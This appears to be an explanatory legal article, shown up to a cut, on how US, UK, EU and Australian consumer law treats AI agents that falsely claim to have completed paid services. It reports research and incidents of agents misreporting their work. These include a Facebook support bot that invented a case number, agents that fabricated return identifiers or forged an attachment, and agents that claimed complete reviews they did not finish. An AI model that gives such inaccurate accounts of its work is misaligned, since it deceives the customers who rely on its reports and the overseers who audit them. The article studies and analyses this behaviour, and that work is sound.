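# Consumer protection law and AI agents that claim to have completed paid services

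## What a false completion report is and how often AI agents make one

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling other systems, such as a booking site, a payment service or a public register. Companies sell agents to the public and also sell services that agents perform, including travel booking, customer support, background checks and written reports on the condition of a house. The customer seldom watches the work but receives a message at the end, in which the agent sometimes claims to have done something it has not done.

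Consumer protection law prohibits businesses from misleading customers or keeping money for services they did not deliver. In the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia, its rules cover goods and services in general, and few mention AI agents. Applying them to an agent's false message raises questions about what the message conveyed to the customer, who is legally responsible for it, and whether it matters that nobody at the company meant to deceive. The answers depend a good deal on what happens inside the software.

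### From request to final report

A task starts with a request in ordinary language, say for a double room in Leeds on Friday. The model responds with text, some of which is a tool call, a structured instruction that the surrounding software passes to another system. That system may return a list of rooms, a confirmation, an error message or nothing. The software adds any reply to the model's input, the model writes its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report to the customer. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a chain of steps, each consisting of reasoning, an action and an observation, with the report at the end. The execution log is the saved record of the calls and replies.

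Nothing in this design forces the report to match the log. In a conventional booking program, a programmer has usually made the words "booking confirmed" appear only after the hotel's system returns a confirmation. An agent has no such check unless someone builds one. The model writes the final report the way it writes everything else, by producing a plausible continuation of the text so far, and "Your room is booked" is a plausible end to an errand. The model can write that sentence after receiving an error message, or without having called the hotel's system at all.

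Training may push a model towards making false completion reports. Developers refine their models by rewarding outputs that a human or automatic grader judges to be good. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that this does little harm on easy tasks, where doing the work and reporting it go together. On long or tedious tasks, the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not, and a grader that sees only the report may even mark down an agent that admits to a gap. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI's own account in support of it. OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts.

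Businesses can create the same pressure after training. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who measured a support agent by how fast it resolved tickets. The user said the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything worked. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that agents hid failures more often when their instructions demanded a strict output format. A multiple-choice answer leaves no room to report that a file could not be opened, and an inspection template with only "pass" and "fail" boxes presumably has the same problem.

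### The definition

A false completion report is an AI agent's statement to a customer that it has completed a task when it has done only part of it or none of it.

Guo and colleagues put much the same idea into a formula. Let g be the customer's goal, τ the execution log and R the final report. A function Φ takes the goal together with either the log or the report, and returns 1 if that evidence indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. The agent has misreported when

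Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which can only happen if the report scores 1 and the log scores 0. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both counts and falls outside the definition. So does an agent that could not open the customer's file, answered from a web search instead, and told the customer so.

Guo and colleagues call the mismatch deception. Xu and colleagues make the same comparison but avoid the word, because a gap between report and log does not prove intent to mislead. The neutral usage suits legal questions better, since a court may have to decide whether there was intent. Engineers also use the term hallucination for a false output that results from a model's limits rather than a decision to mislead, and a false completion report may well be one. Smyth and colleagues point out that a false completion report differs in the evidence against it. The agent's own records are enough to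 check whether it booked a room, while checking a model's claim about the height of a mountain requires an outside source such as an atlas.

A score of 0 or 1 is too coarse for many real cases, because the agent has often done some of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested delivery had not happened. Another agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check result for the old version. In both cases the agent did real work and the checks passed, but this did not establish what the agent claimed.

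An agent can also mislead by omission. If it reads half of a set of documents and hands over a review that looks finished, it may not have explicitly stated anything false. Smyth and colleagues count such omissions separately from explicit false claims and use "misleading" to cover both. Percentages in this field can vary greatly depending on which of the two a study counts.

### The invented case number

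In April 2026, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported on Daniel Fisk Bennett, a counselor and video creator in Pierce County, Washington. He had started to earn money from his content on Facebook but had trouble getting paid, and he needed to change the name on his page to his legal name. After days of unproductive exchanges with Facebook's AI support agent, he pressed for a human and asked whether the agent was really escalating his request or only saying so. The agent replied that it was "actually escalating it", told him to expect a response soon from a human agent, and gave him a case number.

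Fisk Bennett grew suspicious and asked whether the bot had claimed to create a ticket just to satisfy him. It replied, "I generated a fake Case ID to play along and provide a response." It added that it had not created a ticket and offered to try creating a real one.

Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that the behavior did not surprise her. If a made-up ticket number satisfies the user, she said, it is "a fully valid solution under the metric that it's optimizing for." Fisk Bennett filed a complaint with the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The station contacted Meta, which owns Facebook, three times over ten days and had received no reply by its deadline. The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, while the station was interviewing Fisk Bennett.

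The incident is one of the clearest examples of a false completion report on the public record, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the bot's confession was generated in the same way as its original claim, and in answer to a leading question, so it could also be false. Meta's execution log would settle the matter, but Meta has not published it. Second, the story does not describe Fisk Bennett as paying for the support. The false statement had a cost because he was trying to collect money, but nobody had charged him for opening a ticket.

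### Neighboring failures

Several other things go wrong with AI agents, and the law may treat them differently.

Wrong advice is a false statement about the world or a company's terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The chatbot did not claim to have carried out a task. A customer can sometimes check advice against a published policy, but has nothing comparable to look up when an agent reports that it has filed a form.

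An unauthorised action differs from a false completion report in that the agent really does something, but without the customer's permission. Most of the 2026 complaints about Instinct, a personal assistant that users text on iMessage or WhatsApp and connect to their credit cards and email, are about unauthorised actions. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), a commentary piece that relays users' posts and other outlets' stories, describes a user who asked for a flight's cancellation terms and found that the bot had cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles reportedly paid a $200 fee over a restaurant booking he had not authorised. The restaurant platform Resy temporarily suspended another user's account after the bot flooded it with reservation attempts. These are users' own stories, reported second-hand. If they are accurate,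 the cancellation and the booking really took place, and the dispute is over whether the customer had permitted them.

An AI agent can act without authority and misreport the result in the same episode, for example by booking the wrong hotel and then reporting that it booked the right one.

A false completion report also differs from human fraud presented as AI. A seller may advertise an automated inspection while knowing that no inspection of any kind takes place, or may write false results itself and attribute them to software. The allegations against the compliance start-up Delve, for instance, concern the company's conduct. In a false completion report as defined here, the model produces the false statement, and possibly no one at the company knew of it before the customer did. The customer usually cannot tell which of these has happened, and a company accused of fraud has an obvious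 reason to blame the software.

### Three examples and the parties to them

Three invented examples cover most of the ground.

A couple about to buy a house pay $450 for a home inspection report written by an AI agent. The agent is supposed to gather photographs and moisture readings from a local inspector's visit and write them up. The inspector never visits, but the agent still sends a report listing the roof, wiring and drains as "inspected, no defects", and the couple complete the purchase.

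A homeowner pays a home-repair platform $25 to check that an electrician holds a current licence. The agent is supposed to search the state's licence register. Its log contains no search, but the message to the homeowner reads "Licence verified."

A traveller pays a travel site $600 for three nights in a hotel. When the site's AI agent tries to book the room, the hotel's reservation system returns an error. The agent writes "Your room is booked" anyway and supplies a confirmation number that the hotel never issued. The traveller learns at the front desk that there is no booking.

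Each of these involves up to five parties. The model developer trains the language model. The vendor sells an agent, or a service that an agent performs. The deployer is a business that uses an agent, often one bought from a vendor, to serve its own customers. The customer asks for the task and usually pays for it. The outside supplier is whoever should have done or confirmed the real-world part, such as the local inspector, the licence register or the hotel. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, if the travel site built its own agent on another firm's model, it is both vendor and deployer.

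A wronged customer has three routes to a remedy. A regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, can investigate the company and seek orders, refunds or penalties. The customer can also bring a private suit for compensation, or file a card dispute asking the bank that issued the card to reverse the charge.

### How often it happens

Five studies from late 2025 and 2026 measure something close to false completion reports. Three tested agents on set tasks, and two examined real use, mostly by programmers. None sampled customers of a booking, inspection or licence-checking service. Their main figures range from 0% to 97.5%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

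The highest figures come from tasks that nobody could have completed. Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, gave them to agents running on 11 models, and broke something in each agent's environment. In one group, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but every tool for reading it was broken. The share of cases in which the agent did not report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another group, the requested file was unreadable, but the same folder held a readable file with a similar name. GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without disclosing it in 90% of cases. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and saved it as if it were the original.

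These rates measure how often agents hide a failure when one occurs, not how often tasks fail. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. But tools do break in ordinary commerce, and the hotel's error message is an example.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to consumer errands, using 477 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Amazon, Venmo, Spotify and similar services. Each task put the agent under pressure through an official-looking notice forbidding part of the job, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a cap on the number of queries. The agent could always give an honest answer. A judging model then compared what each agent had told the user with what it had seen and done. The judging model found deception by Claude Opus 5 in none of 472 decisive judgments, by GPT-6 Astra in 7 of 405 (1.73%),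 by GPT-5.6 Sol in 62 of 414 (14.98%) and by Gemini 3.1 Pro in 114 of 459 (24.84%).

The individual cases resemble consumer complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance in a Gmail clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX hit login errors while trying to return goods to Amazon, made up the return identifiers, and reported success. In a third task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet but could not read the attachment. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. An agent that admitted the same problem received a lower task-completion score, a small example of the training pressure described above.

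The percentages in AgentDecept are shares of decisive judgments on tasks that the researchers designed to create a conflict, so they are not rates for ordinary shopping. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested, so small differences between models call for some caution.

Agents also misreport when nothing is broken and nobody applies pressure. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios: three involved software code, one a collection of mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog of work. Each set was short enough for the model to handle all at once. The researchers applied a generous test, giving an agent credit for a whole file if a single line unique to that file had reached the model. Even so, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

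In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Together, these misleading reports make up the paper's headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs. Across all runs, the agent made an explicit false claim in 35.9% and a misleading report of either kind in about 55%. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

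Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, against 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted to a partial review, but their readers at least knew the review was unfinished. Like readers of the false claims, the couple with the home inspection report have no such warning. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to hand parts of the job to subordinate agents. Coverage improved, but when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

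The researchers warn against extending these rates to all agent tasks. They used only five scenarios and made them demanding on purpose, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The comparison with AgentDecept supports their warning. Claude Opus 5 received no deceptive verdicts in that study, but in this one it falsely claimed completeness in 36 of 61 incomplete reviews. A long, dull job seems to have been a harder test of its reporting than a conflict of interest, though the two studies also used different judges and definitions. A vendor could not safely infer from a good score on one kind of task that the same model reports honestly on another.

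The best evidence from real work comes from programmers. Yang and colleagues sampled conversations between developers and coding agents and examined 435 of the agents' reports on their own work. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This figure is more informative than the laboratory rates because it comes from ordinary reports on ordinary jobs. It is probably too high for false completion reports in the strict sense, because it includes wrong counts and faulty technical explanations. In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, which the agents conceded when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged claim. These users could run the program and see that it did not work, but the homeowner has no similar way to test "Licence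 verified."

The last figure, 10.3%, is a share of described failures, not of users or tasks. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. A classifier picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent failing the person who had delegated work to it, and drew 6,623 excerpts from them. Of these, 679 described "execution misrepresentation", meaning that the agent reported actions it had not taken. Dividing those 679 excerpts by the total number of posts collected gives less than half a percent, but that is no better as a rate, since most posts were about something else.

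Complaint counts would be a poor guide even with a better denominator. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how common a failure was on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it. The users rated execution misrepresentation as serious and hard to notice, although only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. People do not complain about a booking that they believe exists, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear mainly from customers who have already discovered that the report was false, like the traveller at the front desk.

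### What the developers disclose

Model developers track the problem themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety document published with the models on September 1, measures "false completion claims", which it defines as "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not." In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than its predecessors. According to the card, the scores depend on the scenarios chosen and are mainly useful for comparing models.

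The same card does give one rate, from an automatic check during training that flagged episodes in which the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the check flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.18% rate is far below the 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 in the file-review study, but the two figures hardly conflict, because they cover different models and count different things. Anthropic counted across all episodes, whether or not the work was complete, and built the check to catch only clear-cut contradictions. Smyth and colleagues counted only incomplete reviews, on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

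OpenAI has published less that directly addresses false claims of completion. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no separate figure for false claims of completion. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. They also quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." A vendor that builds a booking or inspection service on one of these models can therefore read about the failure in the developer's documents.

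Some false completion reports can be detected. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares an agent's report with its records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. Xu and colleagues monitored the internal signals of three small models as they worked and prompted them to re-examine their evidence when the risk looked high, which cut false claims of completion by 40.6% on average. Neither group tried its method on a consumer service. Customers ordinarily have neither the execution log that the first method needs nor the access to the model's internals that the second needs.

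## When a false report counts as a deceptive practice

Consumer law's rules on false statements to customers predate AI agents. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that the same rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent. It also warned that AI models can "hallucinate" inaccurate results. Elsewhere, the main task is to compare the agent's message with the wording of those older rules.

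### The US federal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception, which has a separate test from unfairness, is the more natural fit for a false completion report, but the Act does not define it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter from the agency's chairman to a congressional committee, sets out a test drawn from earlier rulings. Under that test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

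Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted. The Commission appended the statement to a 1984 decision, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992, according to an outline of advertising law published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers. The FTC (2016) restated the test in an enforcement policy.

The invented licence check shows how the elements apply. The homeowner paid the platform $25 to check an electrician's licence, but the agent reported "Licence verified" without searching the state register.

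**A representation likely to mislead.** The FTC takes the meaning of an express claim from its words. For an implied claim, it looks at the whole document or transaction, and sometimes requires outside evidence such as a consumer survey. "Licence verified" is an express claim that a check took place. The execution log has no record of a search, so the claim is false.

A message saying that an electrician's licence has been "verified" is false if the platform never checked it, even if the licence turns out to be valid, because the message conveys both that the licence is current and that the platform looked it up. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, if a seller's words have more than one reasonable meaning and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule would also weaken a platform's defence that "verified" meant only that the electrician had ticked a box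 saying he was licensed.

The test is whether the message was likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to show that this homeowner believed it. The FTC also lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices that it or the courts have found deceptive. The failure to do the search could therefore support a deception case alongside the false message.

A literally true report can still be deceptive if it leaves something out. Suppose the agent does search the register, finds a licence that expired in March, and writes "Licence found." The homeowner would reasonably take this to mean that the electrician may work today. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive when the seller's words or conduct create a reasonable but false expectation and the missing information would have corrected it. The same reasoning covers an agent that hands over a half-done review as if it were finished.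 An omission is not deceptive merely because the customer would have found the missing fact useful.

The FTC judges a claim by how **a consumer acting reasonably** would understand it, so a seller is not responsible for every misunderstanding. The 1983 statement quotes an older ruling that the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may think all of it comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

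A homeowner who pays $25 for a licence check and gets a short, unqualified answer has little reason to doubt it. The FTC considers whether the information was available elsewhere, so the platform might argue that the homeowner could have searched the public register, but the homeowner paid to avoid doing that search.

The platform has a somewhat better argument in the FTC's enforcement policy. The agency looks closely before bringing a deception case over a product that is inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little incentive to lie about it. A $25 check is inexpensive, but most homeowners seldom need one, and they cannot tell from the message whether anybody searched the register.

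The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so it would not ordinarily need a survey to show that homeowners care whether a licence check took place. The company can offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

The reason for the presumption fits advertising better than an agent's report. The FTC quotes the Supreme Court's observation that a business's willingness to promote its products reflects a belief that consumers are interested in the advertising. The platform could argue that "Licence verified" is no evidence of what customers value, because a language model produced the words and no one at the platform chose them. That argument would probably not help much, because the FTC also presumes that information about the central characteristics of a service is material, and a search of the register is all the homeowner bought.

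The message is also likely to change what the homeowner does. A homeowner who knew that no search had taken place could look up the licence, ask for the $25 back or delay hiring the electrician. The FTC considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so the homeowner can be injured in this sense even if the electrician is licensed and does excellent work.

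Some false completion reports would not count as deceptive because they are not material. Suppose an agent claims to have examined 12 photographs of a house but examined only 11. The claim is false, and because it is express, it is presumed material. The company might rebut that presumption if the unexamined photograph was a duplicate, but this would be much harder if the photograph showed a crack in the foundation.

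None of the three elements requires proof that the company intended to deceive anyone.

### Texas and California

Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they generally turn to state consumer statutes. Two of these statutes have provisions that describe false completion reports almost exactly.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act combines a general ban on false, misleading or deceptive practices with a long list of specific ones. Item 22 in section 17.46(b) of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* covers representing that someone performed work or services on goods, or replaced parts in them, when this did not happen. A typical example is a garage that charges for a repair it never made. In *Bossier Chrysler Dodge II, Inc. v. Rauschenberg*, the owner of a pickup truck included this item among his claims against a dealership.

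The words "on goods" exclude much of what AI agents do. Searching a licence register or reserving a hotel room is not work on goods. But the home inspection may qualify, because the Texas act defines goods to include real property purchased or leased for use. The vendor could argue that inspecting a house is not work performed "on" it, since the inspector doesn't change it. The couple could reply that the item also covers "services", which the act defines to include services furnished in connection with the sale of goods. The text does not clearly settle whether the inspection qualifies.

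The limit matters most in private suits. *Texas*, a book chapter on the statute, explains that the state attorney general can sue under either the general ban or the list. A customer suing over a deceptive practice must show that the practice is on the list, though the act also allows suits on other grounds, such as breach of warranty. In the attorney general's cases, the act directs courts to follow the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 as far as possible, so an attorney general could argue the licence case much as the FTC would.

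The homeowner would need another item on the list. Item 5 covers claiming that services have characteristics or benefits they lack, and a check that never took place arguably lacks the benefit the platform claimed for it. The item also covers claiming that a person has a status they lack, which fits well if the electrician is unlicensed but not if he holds a licence.

California's provision is broader because it is not confined to work on goods. Section 1770(a)(16) of its Civil Code, reprinted in a bill on the legislative database LegiScan, covers a seller who claims to have supplied what the customer was buying, in line with an earlier representation, but has not done so. This wording can describe the licence check, the hotel booking and the inspection report, because in each case the company promised something, failed to supply it, and then told the customer that it had.

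The customer must identify the previous representation. This is easy when a web page offers a "$25 licence check," but the advertising for a general-purpose assistant may not promise any particular errand. The customer might then cite the agent's own earlier message, such as "I'll search the register now," as the previous representation. This reading is plausible because the provision does not require the promise to have appeared in an advertisement.

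### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

The British and European rules have a common origin and remain similar. Under both, the test is whether a trader gave false or misleading information and whether it was likely to change a "transactional decision" by the average consumer, such as whether to buy a service or ask for a refund. The second part serves roughly the same purpose as materiality in the FTC's test.

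Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists the subjects that false information must concern for a practice to be misleading. Several fit the invented examples. "Your room is booked" misstates the existence of the product, if the product is the reservation. "Licence verified" misstates the execution of the checking service and, if the electrician is unlicensed, may also misstate a trader's qualifications. "Inspected, no defects" misstates the results of checks on a product, since buildings count as products under the directive. According to the European Commission, amendments to the directive took effect in 2022 and on 27 September 2026, and the directive is part of a wider review of digital fairness.

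The UK replaced its version of these rules with the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose provisions on unfair trading came into force on 6 April 2025. Section 226 covers false or misleading information about a product, a trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision," with no fixed list of subjects. The CMA's guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), keeps most of the old list as examples, including the results of tests and checks.

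The UK also changed the wording of the required effect. Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive* explains that under the earlier regulations a practice had to "materially distort" consumers' economic behavior, or be likely to, whereas the new Act requires only a likely effect on a decision. The change seems unlikely to matter when an agent reports that a nonexistent booking is confirmed, but it could make some difference when an agent exaggerates a minor part of its work.

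A bigger difference from US law is whose understanding counts. The FTC can act if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled. The British and European test is whether the practice would mislead an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, or an average member of a particular group if the trader targets that group. Suppose an agent replies "Your request has been processed" after a hotel booking fails. Perhaps a quarter of customers would think they had a room, while the rest would wait for a confirmation. The FTC would have a case, but a British or European authority might have more difficulty. If the agent instead writes "Your room is booked," the difference doesn't help the company, because the average customer would also be misled.

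Australian law is broader. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, as quoted in Australian Competition Law's *Misleading or deceptive conduct*, prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that "is misleading or deceptive or is likely to mislead or deceive." It does not separately require that the conduct affect a purchase or other transactional decision. The false count of photographs could therefore breach section 18 even if the error made no difference to the buyer, although a buyer seeking damages would have to show a loss.

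Australian law also has two narrower provisions. Section 29 prohibits particular false statements made in connection with the supply or promotion of goods or services, including a false representation that services are "of a particular standard, quality, value or grade" (quoted in Australian Contract Law's *Australian Consumer Law*). A report of a full inspection arguably misstates the quality of an inspection that covered only half the house. If the agent did nothing at all, the lie is about whether there was a service. Section 34, which deals with misleading conduct about the nature of services and similar matters, fits that case better.

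A regulator has reason to try the narrower provisions even though section 18 is easier to satisfy. The chapter on criminal offences in the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) has counterparts to sections 29 and 34 but not to section 18.

Under all these rules, somebody has to prove that the report was false, and the customer rarely has the execution log. Regulators are in a better position. According to the CMA's guidance, if a trader cannot produce evidence for a factual claim about a product, the authority or a court may find the claim false for that reason. The EU directive's preamble supports giving courts and authorities the power to demand such evidence, and Australia's regulator can issue notices requiring a business to substantiate its claims. A vendor that does not keep its logs may therefore be unable to defend a true report.

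### Reports made after the sale

A company might object that deception law concerns how customers come to buy something. By the time the agent reports on its work, the customer has placed the order and often paid. On this view, a false completion report may be a breach of contract but cannot be a deceptive sales practice.

These laws can cover false statements made after the customer has agreed to buy. The Texas and California items both refer to work or services already supplied, so a seller would normally breach them after that point. The EU directive applies "before, during and after" a transaction. Under the UK Act, it doesn't matter whether the trader's conduct comes before, during or after the supply. In the United States, the 1983 statement treats a misrepresentation as material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it, which can include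 conduct other than buying. As an example, the FTC cites its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which would matter mainly to people who already owned the car.

This breadth makes practical sense because customers still have decisions to make after they place an order, and a completion report often determines what they decide.

The most obvious decision a false report can affect is whether to pay. An opinion published by Texas Courts describes a dispute over air ducts in which a contractor billed in stages as work was completed. The customer said he had withheld payment of an $11,900 invoice because the work it listed as complete was unfinished. He might well have paid if he had believed the invoice. An AI agent's false completion report can likewise lead to payment when a platform charges the customer's card on completion, or when a subscriber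 renews because last month's errands all appear to have been done.

Customers who have already paid can still ask for a refund, complain or find a replacement. The traveller who has paid $600 and is told "Your room is booked" has no reason to do any of these. If the agent had reported the hotel's error message, the traveller could have demanded the money back and booked elsewhere while there were still rooms. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* names decisions about refunds and about paying a debt as transactional decisions, and the EU definition expressly includes decisions not to act, so it covers a customer who does nothing because everything seems to be in order.

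The couple bought the $450 inspection report before the AI agent wrote it, but the false report still influences a much larger decision, whether to complete the purchase of the house. Under the FTC's test, the company can hardly argue that a description of the roof and wiring was unlikely to affect what the couple did.

A UK customer's right to compensation may be narrower than the CMA's enforcement powers. Section 232 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which was not yet in force in April 2026, would give consumers special rights of redress for a misleading action only if it was a significant factor in their decision to enter a contract or pay for the product. A homeowner who pays $25 after reading "Licence verified" could meet this condition. The traveller apparently could not, having paid before the false confirmation, although the CMA could treat that message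 as a misleading action. The traveller would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which the Act leaves in place. Until the new scheme starts, the Act preserves the corresponding part of the 2008 regulations.

### A private message to one customer

Unlike advertising, an agent's report usually goes to one person, so a company could argue that a single mistaken message is a customer-service error and not a "commercial practice". This argument has some merit, since few people would want a regulator to pursue every shop assistant who gives the wrong delivery date.

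Under the CMA's guidance for the UK, a single act or omission is a commercial practice, whether or not the trader repeats it. The EU's highest court took the same view in *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a case about a cable company's wrong answer to one subscriber. Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes that the court ruled against the opinion of its Advocate General.

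US federal law covers "acts or practices", so its wording does not require repeated conduct. In its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC lists false oral statements among deceptive practices and says it considers the whole course of dealing between a company and its customers. The relevant entries in the Texas and California lists of deceptive practices refer only to "representing" something and do not require that the statement reach the public.

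Under the Australian Consumer Law, section 18 applies to conduct in trade or commerce and section 29 to representations connected with supply, so a private message can fall under both. But section 34 concerns conduct liable to mislead "the public", according to LegalVision's *Illegal conduct in advertising and marketing under the Australian Consumer Law*. A company whose agent sent one false licence report to one homeowner could reasonably argue that it had not misled the public. The argument would be weaker if the agent had sent similar reports to thousands of people.

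Even where the objection fails as law, it has some practical force, because a regulator with limited staff is unlikely to sue over one $25 check. But a platform's agent may handle the same task for every customer, and a fault that produces one false report can produce others. After a single complaint, a regulator could demand the logs and find out how often the agent had reported searches it never made.

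### When the customer is a business

Many AI agents work for businesses. A letting agency might use one to check tradespeople, or a small manufacturer might use one to book freight. These businesses are customers of the vendors that supply their agents, but whether they can use consumer protection law against a false completion report depends far more on the jurisdiction than on the report.

The EU directive protects natural persons acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A company is therefore never a consumer, and a self-employed electrician is not one when buying for work. The UK Act is slightly broader and covers individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their business. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* gives the example of a sole trader who works from home and buys a printer. If 95% of the printer's intended use is for the business, the buyer is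 unlikely to count as a consumer.

It can be hard to tell whether people who earn money online are acting as consumers. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who received the invented case number from Facebook's support agent, wanted help getting paid for his videos. He lives in Washington State, where British law does not apply, but a British creator in his position could well face the argument that the request served a business.

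The CMA directs companies that deal only with other businesses to separate rules, the Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008. These cover marketing, so they may not apply to a report that is sent after the sale and promotes nothing. A statement made to a business can still come under the consumer rules if it relates to what consumers eventually buy. The CMA gives the example of a clothing supplier that misstates the recycled content of its products to retailers. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells false inspection reports to estate agents, knowing that the agents pass them to home buyers, could be liable under the consumer rules even if it never deals with the buyers.

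The Texas act counts partnerships and corporations as consumers, unless they have assets of $25 million or more or belong to an entity of that size. In June 2025, an appeals court in Austin upheld a judgment for a company that had paid for building work on its commercial premises and not received it, according to TCJL's *Austin Court of Appeals Affirms Significant DTPA Judgment*. Smaller deployers could therefore use the act against a vendor if the false report fits one of the listed items.

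The FTC's 1983 statement does not limit "consumer" to people who buy for their households. One of its examples is a drug advertisement aimed at doctors, which the FTC would judge in light of their knowledge and sophistication. This suggests that the test can protect professional buyers, but also that a seller could expect more skepticism from them. A bare "Done" would mislead a software company that builds agents less easily than it would a homeowner. Expertise helps less with a specific false statement such as "Search completed at 10:42," because an expert without the log can't check it any better than a homeowner can.

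Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law avoids most of this difficulty, since it prohibits misleading conduct without limiting its protection to consumers.

A property company with the equivalent of $30 million in assets that bought the same false licence check could rely on section 18 in Australia. In Texas it would be too large to sue as a consumer, and the main British and European rules would exclude it because it is not an individual. The FTC could still bring a deception case under its reading of "consumer", and would ask how a reasonable property manager would have understood the words "Licence verified."

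## Whether an unintended software error counts

A home-repair platform whose agent wrote "Licence verified" without searching the register might admit that the message was false and important to the homeowner, yet still deny breaking the law. Its best argument has three premises:

1. The message was a hallucination and came from the limits of the language model.
2. Nobody at the platform chose to send a false message or knew that the agent had sent one.
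3. Consumer protection law punishes businesses that choose to mislead their customers.

If all three are true, the platform had an accident and did not commit a deceptive practice. The argument fits most people's moral intuition that a liar deserves harsher judgment than someone who passes on a mistake. The FTC also gave it some support in July 2026, when it proposed to treat hallucinations more leniently than deliberate distortions.

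### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The proposal grew out of a dispute over state regulation of AI, and hallucinations were a side issue. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models." On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) responded with a draft, which it had voted 2-0 to release for public comment. The draft's examples included Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the act exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use their products.

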